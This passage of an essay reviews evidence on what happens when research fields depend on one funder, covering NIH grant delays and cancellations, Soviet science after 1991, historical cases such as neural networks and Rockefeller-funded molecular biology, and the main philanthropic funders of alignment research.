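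In delayed labs with one R01, spending began to drop about three months before the old grant expired. In the worst month it was 96% lower than in labs without a delay, and it didn't catch up until about nine months after expiry. From three months before expiry to a year after, the delayed labs spent 52% less in total. Some of the early gap may come from the comparison labs, which could have started spending their new budgets as soon as they learned that their grants would be renewed. Labs with several R01s kept their spending stable but employed somewhat fewer people.

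*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university records to tax and census data to track where lab staff went. For people in labs with one R01, a funding delay of more than 30 days raised the probability of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase, which implies a usual rate of about 7 or 8%. About half of the people the delays pushed out of work appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdocs. People from delayed labs who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people whose labs had no delay.

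Staff in labs with several R01s were no more likely to be out of work after a delay, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. But their earnings also fell late in the period.

The NIH does not delay grants at random. It may renew the projects it likes best first, though Tham found no sign that the delayed scientists were already becoming less productive. The evidence that delays affect scientists with one R01 differently from those with several is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the delay itself, because scientists with several R01s tend to be more established and their universities may be more willing to cover a gap. Neither study shows what would happen if a scientist with one R01 received a second. Tham also could not observe universities' internal funding, and the estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether the delays reduced output.

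Several R01s give a lab some protection but not funder diversity, because the NIH pays for all of them. They help because they expire on different dates and a scientist can often pay the same technician from any of them. In the funding-risk formula, the correlation between two R01s is low when a late budget delays only one, and near 1 when the government cancels grants across a whole university. A second grant from a different funder would protect a lab in both situations.

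### Cuts to one federal programme

Other funders have little time to step in when a grant is late. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied deeper cuts, using records of every employee on every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. The records came from the same payroll project that Funk and colleagues used to study mixed funding.

The federal government gives each of its assistance programmes a code, and many of these correspond to a narrow field, such as research on cardiovascular disease. Babina and colleagues looked for programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year, after two years without a large change, and later recovered. They found 61 and compared them with 210 programmes that never had such a fall. They counted researchers as affected if more than half of their money had come from one of the 61. The sample contained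 about 1,300 affected researchers and 16,700 others, including students and support staff.

The cuts probably had more to do with politics than with science. Agencies sometimes trim a programme for a year because Congress has given them too little money, occasionally because it directed funds to unrelated projects. Funding in the affected programmes showed no consistent trend before the cuts. Private companies' patents and start-ups in the same technical areas did not change immediately after the cuts, though they might have if the fields had run out of good ideas.

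The table shows the estimated effects on affected researchers.

| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that had any | +29% |
| Number of publications | −15% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | roughly doubled |
| Chance of joining a brand-new high-tech firm | −80% |
| Chance of working at a university | −30% |

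The programmes themselves recovered within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed lower. All of the effects were among researchers who had not recently won a grant. The timing of a grant therefore mattered here, as it did in the NIH labs.

The lost publications were disproportionately basic, highly cited and in leading journals. The extra patents were less cited than usual, and later inventions in other fields drew on them less. Babina and colleagues consider three explanations, and the evidence best fits the one that private money comes with different contracts. If researchers simply had less money, patents should have fallen along with papers, but they rose. If researchers had only moved from basic to applied work, start-ups should not have fallen so sharply.

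A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish a result or build a company on it, while industry contracts tend to give the sponsor broad rights over what the researchers discover. Over 40% of the patents that went to private owners went to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% that Babina and colleagues would expect by chance. So when companies replaced part of the federal money, some results that researchers would have published or commercialised themselves probably became the sponsor's property.

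Funk and colleagues had already found that groups with mixed funding patented more and published less, but companies might have picked groups that already did so. The budget cuts make it more plausible that the funding caused the difference, but they do not fully separate the effect of having private money from the effect of having less money, because the cuts caused both.

By a rough estimate from these figures, non-federal sources replaced a little over a third of the lost federal money. Federal money made up about 80% of the average researcher's funding, so a 28% fall in it would have cut the total by about 22%, but the total fell by only 14%. This estimate treats averages of percentage changes as if they were dollars, so the true share could be quite different. Private funders supplied about 13% of the average budget, so a 29% rise in their funding would account for only about half of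 the replacement money. The rest presumably came from universities, states and other sources.

The results for publications cover only biomedical papers, and their year-by-year pattern is noisy. Patents and new firms are rare, with about one researcher in 430 patenting in a typical year, so the doubling is probably based on a few dozen cases. The main results are also calculated as if the affected researchers were independent cases, although they belonged to at most 61 programmes, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the published margins of error.

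### Soviet science after 1991

Unlike American researchers, who can apply elsewhere when they lose a grant, Soviet scientists had almost no funder but the state. It paid for nearly everything through block grants, and scientific and party leaders in Moscow set the direction of research in five-year plans. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, most of the money disappeared. Some scientists went unpaid for long periods, and others earned $7 a month or even 20 cents. By 1993, the number of researchers in Russian higher education had fallen by about 35% from its 1991 level, according to government estimates. It had fallen by 31% in industrial science and by 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the best basic research.

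In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. The first programme of his International Science Foundation paid $500, roughly a year's salary, to each scientist who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. Anyone who met this rule and a few other conditions, such as having a low income, received the money automatically. The foundation chose a simple rule so that it could pay people quickly, and the first grants went out four months after the announcement.

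The rule created a natural experiment because a scientist with three qualifying papers got a year's salary, while a similar scientist with two got nothing. Nobody could later add a 1991 paper to qualify. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists just above and just below the cutoff, in a programme that gave grants to over 28,000 people. The grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff, made them significantly more likely to stay in science and had long-lasting effects.

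In an earlier version of the study, Ganguli (2011) reported that the grants' effect on staying in science was strongest outside Moscow, where wages were lower and other jobs and funders were scarcer. In Moscow, the grants seem to have kept some scientists from emigrating. The foundation also gave the top scientists an extra $1,000 to share with their research teams. These team grants led the top scientists to publish more but seem to have made it easier for them to emigrate, perhaps because scientists who kept publishing remained attractive to employers abroad.

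The doubling applies to scientists who had published about three papers in five years, so it could mean less than one extra paper a year. It may not hold for star scientists, who had better chances of finding money elsewhere. Publication counts are whole numbers, so the closest comparison is between people with two papers and people with three, who may differ in other ways. Comparing each group's output before and after the grants accounts for some of these differences.

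Even so, the 28,000 grants of $500 cost only about $14 million in total. Ganguli contrasts the results with studies of rich countries, where an additional grant usually makes little measurable difference because unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. This contrast is some of the better evidence that alternative funders make a field resilient, since losing one funder should do much less damage if applicants can turn to another. But the societies being compared are very different, and a small payment probably did more for people struggling to buy food than it would have for scientists with comfortable salaries.

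The rescue also depended on one man, George Soros. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros significantly reduced the programme after about three years. He had always intended it as a stopgap until more permanent donors arrived, but they had not followed his lead.

### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's cancellation of research grants in 2025 is the largest recent case of a funder withdrawing from work it had already agreed to support. It is a less clean natural experiment than the others because officials chose which grants to cancel partly by topic and partly by university. Differences between researchers who lost grants and those who kept them could therefore reflect what they studied or where they worked, rather than the loss of funding.

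*How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,291 grants that the NIH cancelled between February and August 2025. The grants totalled $5.08 billion, of which $2.45 billion was unspent. Harvard held 28% of the cancelled grants and, by my calculation from the study's figures, about half of the cancelled money. A Harvard scientist with several NIH grants could lose all of them at once.

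Eddy, a 60-year-old computational biologist at Harvard, told Michigan Public in *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) that losing his funding had set his work back a decade. His laboratory is now empty. He would like a younger scientist to take it over, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the cuts fell disproportionately on women and early-career researchers. Assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students held 27% of the cancelled grants, and women held 46%. But the study did not compare these shares with each group's share of all NIH grants, so it cannot show that either group fared worse than others. Full professors lost about 70% of the cancelled money, while assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students lost about 4%. The 4% figure understates the harm to junior researchers, because they are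 often paid from a professor's grant. Oliveira and colleagues also write in their abstract that women had a larger share of their money left unspent, but the figures in their main table are 42% for women and 52% for men.

Research topic also affected who lost funding. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* describes a survey answered by 941 investigators whose grants were cancelled. Nearly half of those who lost a grant for reasons related to equity identified as Black, Indigenous or people of colour. The survey's lead author, Rebecca Fielding-Miller, worries that researchers who cannot or will not move to new topics will drop out, which could change what the field studies for decades.

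The NIH also awarded fewer new grants, which added to the effect of the cancellations. It supported over 2,700 fewer projects in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before, a fall of about 15% in competitive grants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The number of funded projects that mentioned the word "women" fell by 31%. Halfway through fiscal year 2026, the NIH had awarded less than half as many competitive grants as at the same point a year earlier. Much of the 2026 shortfall was delay, since Knott's count for the full year was only about 12% below the last year before Trump took office. Tham and colleagues' results suggest that the delay alone could have caused some laboratories to lose their staff.

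*Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) predicts that the disruption will hurt scientists with a first R01 more than established ones with several grants. This is only a forecast, but it fits the earlier findings. Total NIH funding for medical physics hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but who received it changed a lot, so a field's total can hide large losses for particular groups.

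#### What happened to the people

Most of the evidence on how people were affected comes from surveys. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* reports that a third of the 367 NIH grant holders who answered a *Boston Globe* survey in Massachusetts had laid off workers, and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. In a nationwide survey summarised by Partnership to End Addiction, more than a quarter of federally funded researchers had laid off lab members and more than two in five had cancelled planned research. Scientists who were badly affected were probably more likely to respond, so these figures may be too high for researchers in general.

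Some of the money came back. Healthcare Brew (2026) cites a survey by the health news site STAT in which 35% of affected researchers had recovered all of their funding, 26% some of it and 27% none. Courts had ordered the government to reinstate some grants. But the delayed R01 grants showed that a research team does not necessarily recover when its funding returns.

*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after the policy changes began. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled thinking so six months earlier. The share who thought they would stay in the United States fell by 21 points. The eventual exodus could be much smaller than the survey suggests, because people change plans more easily than jobs and may misremember how they felt before a shock. After a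 delayed R01, the share of people not working in the United States rose by 3 points. But those delays were temporary, and staff who left one lab could look for work in others that still had money.

#### How much other funders replaced

Private foundations responded quickly. According to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026), the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdocs. The Simons Foundation committed $45 million to help institutions in New York State hire 55 junior faculty, and added nearly $34 million to two existing programmes. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 researchers who had lost funding or were waiting for it.

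These sums come to about $135 million, roughly 5% of the money the NIH cancelled. The comparison is loose because the total leaves out other foundations, much of the Simons money went to mathematics and physics, which the NIH hardly supports, and some of the commitments run for several years. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Moore Foundation, told Physics Today that philanthropies can fill small gaps in funding but not large ones.

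The main reason is that foundations give much less than the government. Philanthropy supplied about 15% of the money for basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023. If the federal government supplied 55%, foundations would have to increase their giving by more than a third to offset a 10% federal cut. In the narrower university figures, nonprofit organisations supply less than 6%, so they would have to roughly double their giving.

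This follows from simple arithmetic that applies to any field. Suppose a funder that supplied a share s of the money leaves, and every other funder then gives a fraction g more than before. Together they replace

g(1 − s)/s

of what the field lost. If the others give 20% more, they fully replace a funder that had supplied 10% of the money. They replace 60% of the loss if it had supplied a quarter, 20% if it had supplied half, and only 5% if it had supplied four fifths. A field with evenly sized funders can therefore recover from losing one without asking much of the rest, provided that the others are not in trouble at the same time.

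Foundations may also struggle to meet the demand. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that after the National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion, mostly related to diversity, equity and inclusion, the private foundations that normally fund such work could not support all the researchers who turned to them. Some researchers changed direction to keep paying their students, and the number of software engineering papers on diversity suddenly declined after years of growth.

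Other researchers adapted to the funders that still had money. Peter Stone, who heads the computing school at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Wall Street Journal that he was increasingly seeking money from companies such as Lockheed Martin and Honda, as well as from philanthropists. Andrew Feig of the Research Corporation advised scientists outside the administration's favoured areas, which include AI and quantum information, to be ready to change topic. Mark Raizen, a physicist who relies mostly on philanthropy, said that foundations like risky ideas but tend to stop paying once an idea has worked, whereas federal agencies renew grants for good work.

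### Predictions for a field that loses a funder

These cases suggest some predictions for other fields, and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund is a test of them. Most of the evidence comes from university scientists, mostly in biomedicine. Universities can sometimes cover salaries for a few months, so a field of small nonprofits might lose people faster. Its staff may also leave for different reasons. Physicists in the former Soviet Union in 1993 often left science to earn a living, while a programmer at a nonprofit may leave because a company offers several times the salary.

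1. Groups that depend entirely on the lost funder will suffer most, and groups with other grants will keep most of their staff. The NIH studies support this fairly well, though only for temporary delays. The other grants must come from a funder that the same event does not affect.

2. Junior and temporary staff will leave first, and many will not return. Graduate students and postdocs were the most likely to leave after delays in NIH funding. A count of surviving organisations could miss this, because a laboratory can stay open after most of its trainees have gone.

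3. The harm will begin within weeks or months, sometimes before the money officially stops. A replacement grant that arrives a year later may save a project but not the team. Small, fast grants with simple rules should do a lot of good if applicants have few alternatives, as Soros's did.

4. If the lost funder was large, other funders will replace less than half of its money in the first few years. They replaced perhaps a third in the American programme cuts, and probably less after the 2025 cancellations. If the funder supplied a tenth of the field's money or less, they could replace all of it.

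5. The field will move towards the priorities of the funders that remain. Companies brought more patents and fewer basic papers, and foundations favoured early-career scientists and risky ideas. Topics that only the lost funder supported will shrink most, even if the field's total funding recovers. Established researchers mostly return to their old topics after a targeted grant, so much of this shift will probably come from who stays in the field and who enters it.

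## Historical cases of fields with one funder or several

The natural experiments follow researchers for a few years, but an unpopular idea can take decades to be shown right. Historical cases cover that much time. They can show how a funder's decision came to affect researchers and in what order events happened, but not how often such effects occur. They are also a biased sample, because historians mostly write about ideas that eventually succeeded, and there is little record of approaches that lost their funding and never recovered.

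### Neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify images by adjusting the strength of its connections. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) and an Air Force research centre paid for his machine. The rival approach, symbolic AI, gave computers explicit symbols and rules to reason with. From the early 1960s its main backer was ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which made large, loosely supervised grants to a few laboratories, mainly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Marvin Denicoff, who directed information sciences at ONR, later commented that ARPA spent much more on symbolic AI than ONR spent on Rosenblatt. Neural networks therefore had a separate funder in the 1960s, but a much smaller one.

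In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose laboratory at MIT depended on ARPA funding, published *Perceptrons*. They proved that networks with one layer of adjustable connections could not do some simple tasks, such as telling whether a figure is in one piece, unless some units took input from large parts of the image. They doubted that more layers would help, and nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. Over the next few years, most American AI researchers and funders lost interest in neural networks.

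Researchers in the area disagreed about what Minsky and Papert's proofs implied for neural networks. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the controversy, argues that the usual view, that the proofs ended the approach, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own system for allocating resources. Papert later conceded that he and Minsky had acted partly because they thought neural networks were diverting money and effort from better work.

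Other evidence suggests that the approach was in trouble anyway. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved from neural networks to symbolic AI and robotics by the mid-1960s, and Bernard Widrow at Stanford University turned to signal processing after failing to train networks with several layers. Computers were also a constraint. One reader, commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that useful networks would have needed more silicon than anyone could afford. If so, more funders in 1970 would have made little difference to what networks could do.

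But with more funders, the training method might have come sooner. In 1974 Paul Werbos described backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, in his doctoral thesis at Harvard. Few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986. It is plausible that technical problems drove most people out of the field, and that concentrated funding left few to recognise a solution when it appeared.

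In 1973 the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, published a critical report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He attacked work on robots and general-purpose intelligent programs, but was less critical of practical automation and computer models of the brain. The council reduced its support, and British AI shrank to a handful of universities until a large government programme revived it in 1983. One outsider's opinion did a lot of damage because researchers had no alternative funder. The cuts mainly hurt symbolic AI, so British and American funders had turned against different approaches.

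#### Did a second funder save the idea?

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme on neural computation, led by Hinton. Neural networks were unfashionable again by then, and the programme brought together many of the people who made them successful in the following decade. This alone does not show that one unconventional funder rescued the idea.

Neural network research had already survived the 1970s without the institute, which was founded only in 1982. Stephen Grossberg worked on networks as a mathematician, James Anderson as a psychologist, and Teuvo Kohonen as an engineer in Finland. Kunihiko Fukushima developed a forerunner of modern image-recognition networks at the laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster. Hinton wrote his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh during the British cuts, under a supervisor who had lost faith in neural networks. In the 1980s,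 ONR and a private foundation, the System Development Foundation, helped pay for the San Diego group whose work revived the subject.

By 2004 the programme's leading members also had other support. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio all had professorships, and Canada's national science council gave many professors modest grants for work they chose themselves. A Swiss laboratory outside the programme won image-recognition contests with deep networks in 2011. The Canadian institute probably sped up the revival by getting scattered researchers to meet and work together, but it's hard to argue that the idea would have died without it.

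University posts probably did more to protect neural network research. They are also a form of funder diversity, since hundreds of universities choose whom to hire and then pay them for decades, regardless of ARPA's views. Psychologists and engineers also answered to colleagues who had no stake in the dispute within AI. This protection works best when research is cheap. A professor could study small networks on an ordinary computer, but would have had to stop if the work had needed a particle accelerator.

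### Molecular biology

From 1933 to 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation ran a programme to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who joined the foundation in 1932, designed it and coined the term "molecular biology" for it in 1938. Abir-Am (2010), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, describes the foundation's position between the wars as "solitary splendor". The foundation sponsored research in more than 20 European countries when many of their governments were bankrupt.

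Kohler's *The Management of Science* uses the foundation's archives to show how Weaver gained control over the direction of research. In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities had avoided choosing projects, partly because they feared accusations of dictating to scientists. Instead, they gave buildings and endowments to leading universities. One of the charities, the General Education Board, spent $12.2 million on American natural science. Nine institutions received 98% of the money, but only 1.1% was earmarked for research, and the universities decided what to study.

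Weaver instead favoured project grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects across biochemistry, physiology, genetics and related subjects. He often looked for applicants himself and discreetly influenced their plans. The money reached more research groups than the old endowments had, but one man's plan now determined which projects got it.

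Within biology, this made room for new approaches. Most of Weaver's grants in biochemistry and biophysics went to chemists, physicists, physiologists and other outsiders, while the older leaders of American biochemistry were noticeably absent. He paid for early American ultracentrifuges, which separate large molecules by spinning them very fast, and for work that used isotopes to trace chemicals through the body. A committee of senior biochemists might well have rejected many of these proposals. The studies of scientists' deaths found that outsiders often had to wait until a field's star died, but Weaver could fund outsiders without the approval of the field's leaders.

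The foundation reduced its support for other sciences. Weaver had first proposed supporting mathematics, earth science and the structure of matter as well. The foundation's president removed most of these from the proposal, and the trustees ended the earth science grants in 1934. Under pressure from the Depression, they also trimmed fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine, and abolished the research grants that universities could spend as they liked.

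The foundation's advisers saw the danger at the time. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, warned in 1934 that the plan would tempt scientists to choose subjects in order to get grants. He also doubted that mathematicians and physicists should dominate biology. The trustee Raymond Fosdick, who supported Weaver, admitted that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. He kept the programme but asked for more careful selection.

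Who got the job also mattered. Weaver's predecessor, Herman Spoehr, was a plant physiologist who wanted to fund the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in 1931 after less than a year. Kohler concludes that the choice of field was largely a historical accident that reflected Weaver's own preferences. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's point that decisions vary more over time when fewer people make them.

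#### How much did Rockefeller change?

Historians disagree about how far the Rockefeller Foundation set the direction of molecular biology. *The Molecular Vision of Life* (Kay, 1993) argues that scientists and foundations systematically steered biology towards a preconceived vision of science and society. Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation's contribution to molecular biology as a discipline was more apparent than real. According to *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011), Abir-Am accepted that the foundation had sped up the use of physical techniques in biology. But this does not show that the foundation created the discipline that emerged in the 1960s, after the war had transformed research and its funding. Four historians published replies to Abir-Am.

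Kohler and Abir-Am disagree partly over dates and definitions. Kohler's strongest evidence concerns biochemistry in the 1930s, while Abir-Am asked about a discipline that took shape a generation later. Weaver could have changed biochemistry without causing the later discipline to form.

Weaver's own assessment is useful because he had every reason to exaggerate the effect of the grants. In 1936 he told the foundation that a considerable part of the money had only added to the quantity of research, without significantly changing its nature or quality. This resembles the modern finding that targeted grants rarely move established researchers far from their existing work. He thought some projects would not have happened without the money, including work by the chemist Linus Pauling and by Niels Bohr and his colleagues. Weaver was more successful when he found people who already wanted to cross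 disciplines.

Nobel Prizes are weaker evidence of the Rockefeller Foundation's effect on molecular biology. *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, a forum post that credits the foundation with more or less creating the field, notes that 15 of the 18 Nobel laureates in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 had received its support. But a foundation that funded promising scientists on two continents would have supported many future laureates even if its money had made no difference to them.

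The field had other causes. Weaver's idea was already common among biologists, several of whom were trying to explain genes and hormones chemically. The Nazis drove many scientists out of Europe, and in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, Rheinberger (2012) lists refugees and other émigrés among the field's founders. Rockefeller helped many of them settle. Max Delbrück came to the California Institute of Technology on a Rockefeller fellowship, but Salvador Luria's fellowship came from the Guggenheim Foundation.

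After the war, laboratories in Cambridge, Paris, Geneva, Brussels and California developed different techniques and used different organisms. Rheinberger attributes many of the main discoveries of the 1950s to collaborations between people from these local cultures. From about 1960, European governments founded their own institutes. The field therefore started with a dominant funder and made many of its main discoveries as its funding became more varied. This sequence doesn't prove that varied funding produced the discoveries, since the field's success also attracted governments.

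Accounts of the Rockefeller Foundation's exit from molecular biology differ. The Rockefeller Archive Center presents it as planned, with Weaver moving the money to agriculture once government and industry had begun to fund molecular biology on a larger scale. In Abir-Am's view, the foundation failed to adapt to the new post-war system. Either way, other funders had arrived before it left, unlike when Soros reduced his support for former Soviet scientists.

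### Malaria research and the Gates Foundation

The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation became the dominant funder of malaria research within a few years. According to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008), it had spent about $1.2 billion by early 2008, or roughly $150 million a year since 2000. Annual spending in the 1990s, presumably from all sources, averaged $84 million.

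In a 2007 memorandum to his director general, Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the Gates Foundation's dominance. According to McNeil (2008), *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, in *The New York Times*, Kochi thought it risked stifling the diversity of scientists' views and taking over the WHO's role in making policy. He described leading malaria scientists as "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding linked to that of others in the group. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* summarises his reasoning that each scientist had an interest in protecting the others' work, which was making independent review difficult to get.

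Women's Bioethics Blog's *Science* (2008) noted that the Gates Foundation rejected the charge and that the WHO said Kochi was not speaking for the organisation. Kochi had an institutional interest in the dispute, because the foundation was competing with his department for influence. He also disagreed with the foundation about policy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reports that he accused it of pressing scientists to follow its approach and wanted donors to spend more on mosquito nets.

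His argument about reviewers is plausible. In the studies of drugs and genes, claims from centralised communities replicated less often, and a field whose experts all depend on one funder could easily become centralised. Walgate reported in *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* that just three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year of the foundation's health grants. But nobody seems to have tested whether malaria findings became less reliable or research topics less varied as the foundation grew.

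David McCoy found that nearly two-thirds of the Gates Foundation's $8.95 billion in health grants from 1998 to 2007 went to 20 organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Research Study Raises Questions About Gates Foundation's Health Grants*. Recipients of large malaria grants objected in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, that he had ignored the money these organisations passed on to others. They had an obvious interest in defending their funder, but the objection is fair. McCoy's figures also do not settle Kochi's concern about independent judgement, because they cover all of global health and measure only how concentrated the grants were among recipients.

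There is better evidence that the Gates Foundation changed what malaria researchers worked on. In 2007 Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, a goal that most experts had been reluctant to adopt. Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria* credits her with helping to start a shift across the field. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes new interest in vaccines and pills that would stop people from passing on the parasite. The form of malaria common in Asia and South America, which can hide in the body and return, also got more attention, because eradication would have to include it. One funder's goal made the field's aims more uniform but also brought in neglected problems.

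Malaria research had funders other than Gates. In Devex's *Q&A*, the chair of an alliance of malaria scientists defended funders' freedom to set their own priorities by pointing out that they specialise. The Wellcome Trust, for example, had a strong genomics centre, while Gates funded product development. This division of labour keeps more kinds of work going, but a scientist whose idea Gates rejects has a second chance only if the idea suits Wellcome.

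### Protected space in four European countries

Each case so far follows one field, so none compares the same idea under different funders. Such comparisons are rare. Gläser and Laudel (2016) note in *Governing Science* that science policy scholars and sociologists of science usually work separately, although both are needed to explain how funding affects the content of research.

A European project tried to combine the two by following the same new ideas in Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Sweden. These ideas included Bose–Einstein condensation, in which a gas of atoms cooled to almost absolute zero behaves as a single quantum object; evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in the growth of embryos produce new kinds of animal; and the use of international student tests in educational research. *How do Institutional Changes Affect Scientific Innovations?* (Whitley,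 2014) compared four innovations, while *Where to Go for a Change* (Gläser, Aljets and colleagues) contrasted universities with public research institutes in Germany and the Netherlands.

The project's central concept is "protected space", meaning how long a researcher can work on something, and with what resources, before funders, employers or colleagues can interfere. Wolfgang Ketterle, who made one of the first condensates at MIT in 1995, had an unusual amount of it. The university gave him a start-up package, and his former professor handed over a newly equipped laboratory and two experienced doctoral students. Ketterle could pay for two more students, one from a National Science Foundation grant that he won even though most physicists thought the experiment was impossible. Physicists in the four European countries obtained half as much money for such work.

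The researchers found that when more organisations had a say over research goals, the interests paying for research did not necessarily become more varied. Goals were especially likely to narrow where project grants became more important while governments cut the core funding of universities and institutes. Funders had also come to offer similar amounts of money for similar periods, which made it harder to carry out projects that needed a different amount or length of funding. Biologists who worked on unusual animals also struggled because journals expected standard tests that did not yet exist for those species.

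The size and length of grants can matter as much as the number of funders. Suppose an experiment takes six years, and five independent funders each offer three-year grants that cover half the cost. Each has a 20% chance of backing it. The researcher has a 26% chance of getting the two or more grants needed at once, and then has to succeed again three years later. If the second round is as hard as the first, the chance of finishing is about 7%. A single funder that was just as sceptical but paid the full cost for six years would give the researcher a 20% chance. For a project that needs only one standard grant, the five funders would still be much better.

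The study can't separate the effect of the number of funders from the other differences between the countries. Its samples are also tiny; for instance, only two Swiss groups and one Swedish group tried to make condensates. The study's findings still match the Danish evidence on funders with similar criteria.

### When a dominant funder widens a field

Whether a dominant funder widened or narrowed a field depends partly on where we draw the field's boundary. ARPA widened computer science by building up symbolic AI almost from nothing, but narrowed AI by leaving so little money for other approaches. Weaver widened biology with money that the Rockefeller charities might otherwise have spent on mathematics or geology. A philanthropist who builds a new field, as several have tried to do in alignment research, can make science as a whole more varied and still leave the new field with few ideas.

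It seems to help a field if its dominant funder judges differently from its established leaders. Weaver looked for people whom biochemists ignored. ARPA, by contrast, relied on a few laboratories that were also the main critics of neural networks. Kochi feared that Gates-funded scientists were reviewing one another's work. Longer support, like that from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, may also help.

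It also helps if researchers have an income that the dominant funder does not control. Biochemists whom Weaver passed over could keep their university posts, as could most of the academics who went on studying neural networks. A grant programme cannot easily create this security. In 1938 Weaver called biophysics an "orphan subject", because able young physicists hesitated to enter a profession with so few permanent jobs. Building it up would have required endowing professorships and laboratories, which the Rockefeller Foundation was not willing to do.

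## Who pays for alignment research

A few philanthropic funders pay for most of the alignment research done outside AI companies, and some of them own large stakes in those companies. The available figures overstate spending on alignment research because they cover all of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and training new researchers.

Funding has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019, though the 2019 figure covers only donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The five largest funders plan to give about $1.7 billion in 2026.

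### The largest funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of alignment research. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

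Some of these grants last several years, so the money committed in a year can be much more than grantees spend that year. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

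Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, so the money it directs comes from its clients but passes through one set of advisers. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and about $177 million in the first half of 2026, a pace that would reach roughly $350 million for the full year.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI. That stake was worth about $130 billion in October, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, of which perhaps $250 million will go to "AI resilience". This category includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so much of that money may have little to do with alignment.

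Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. Some of this money is for policy. In autumn 2026 it worked with another foundation on a call for proposals about how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) gives the call's budget as around $10 million.

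The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. It gave about $34 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, and plans to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

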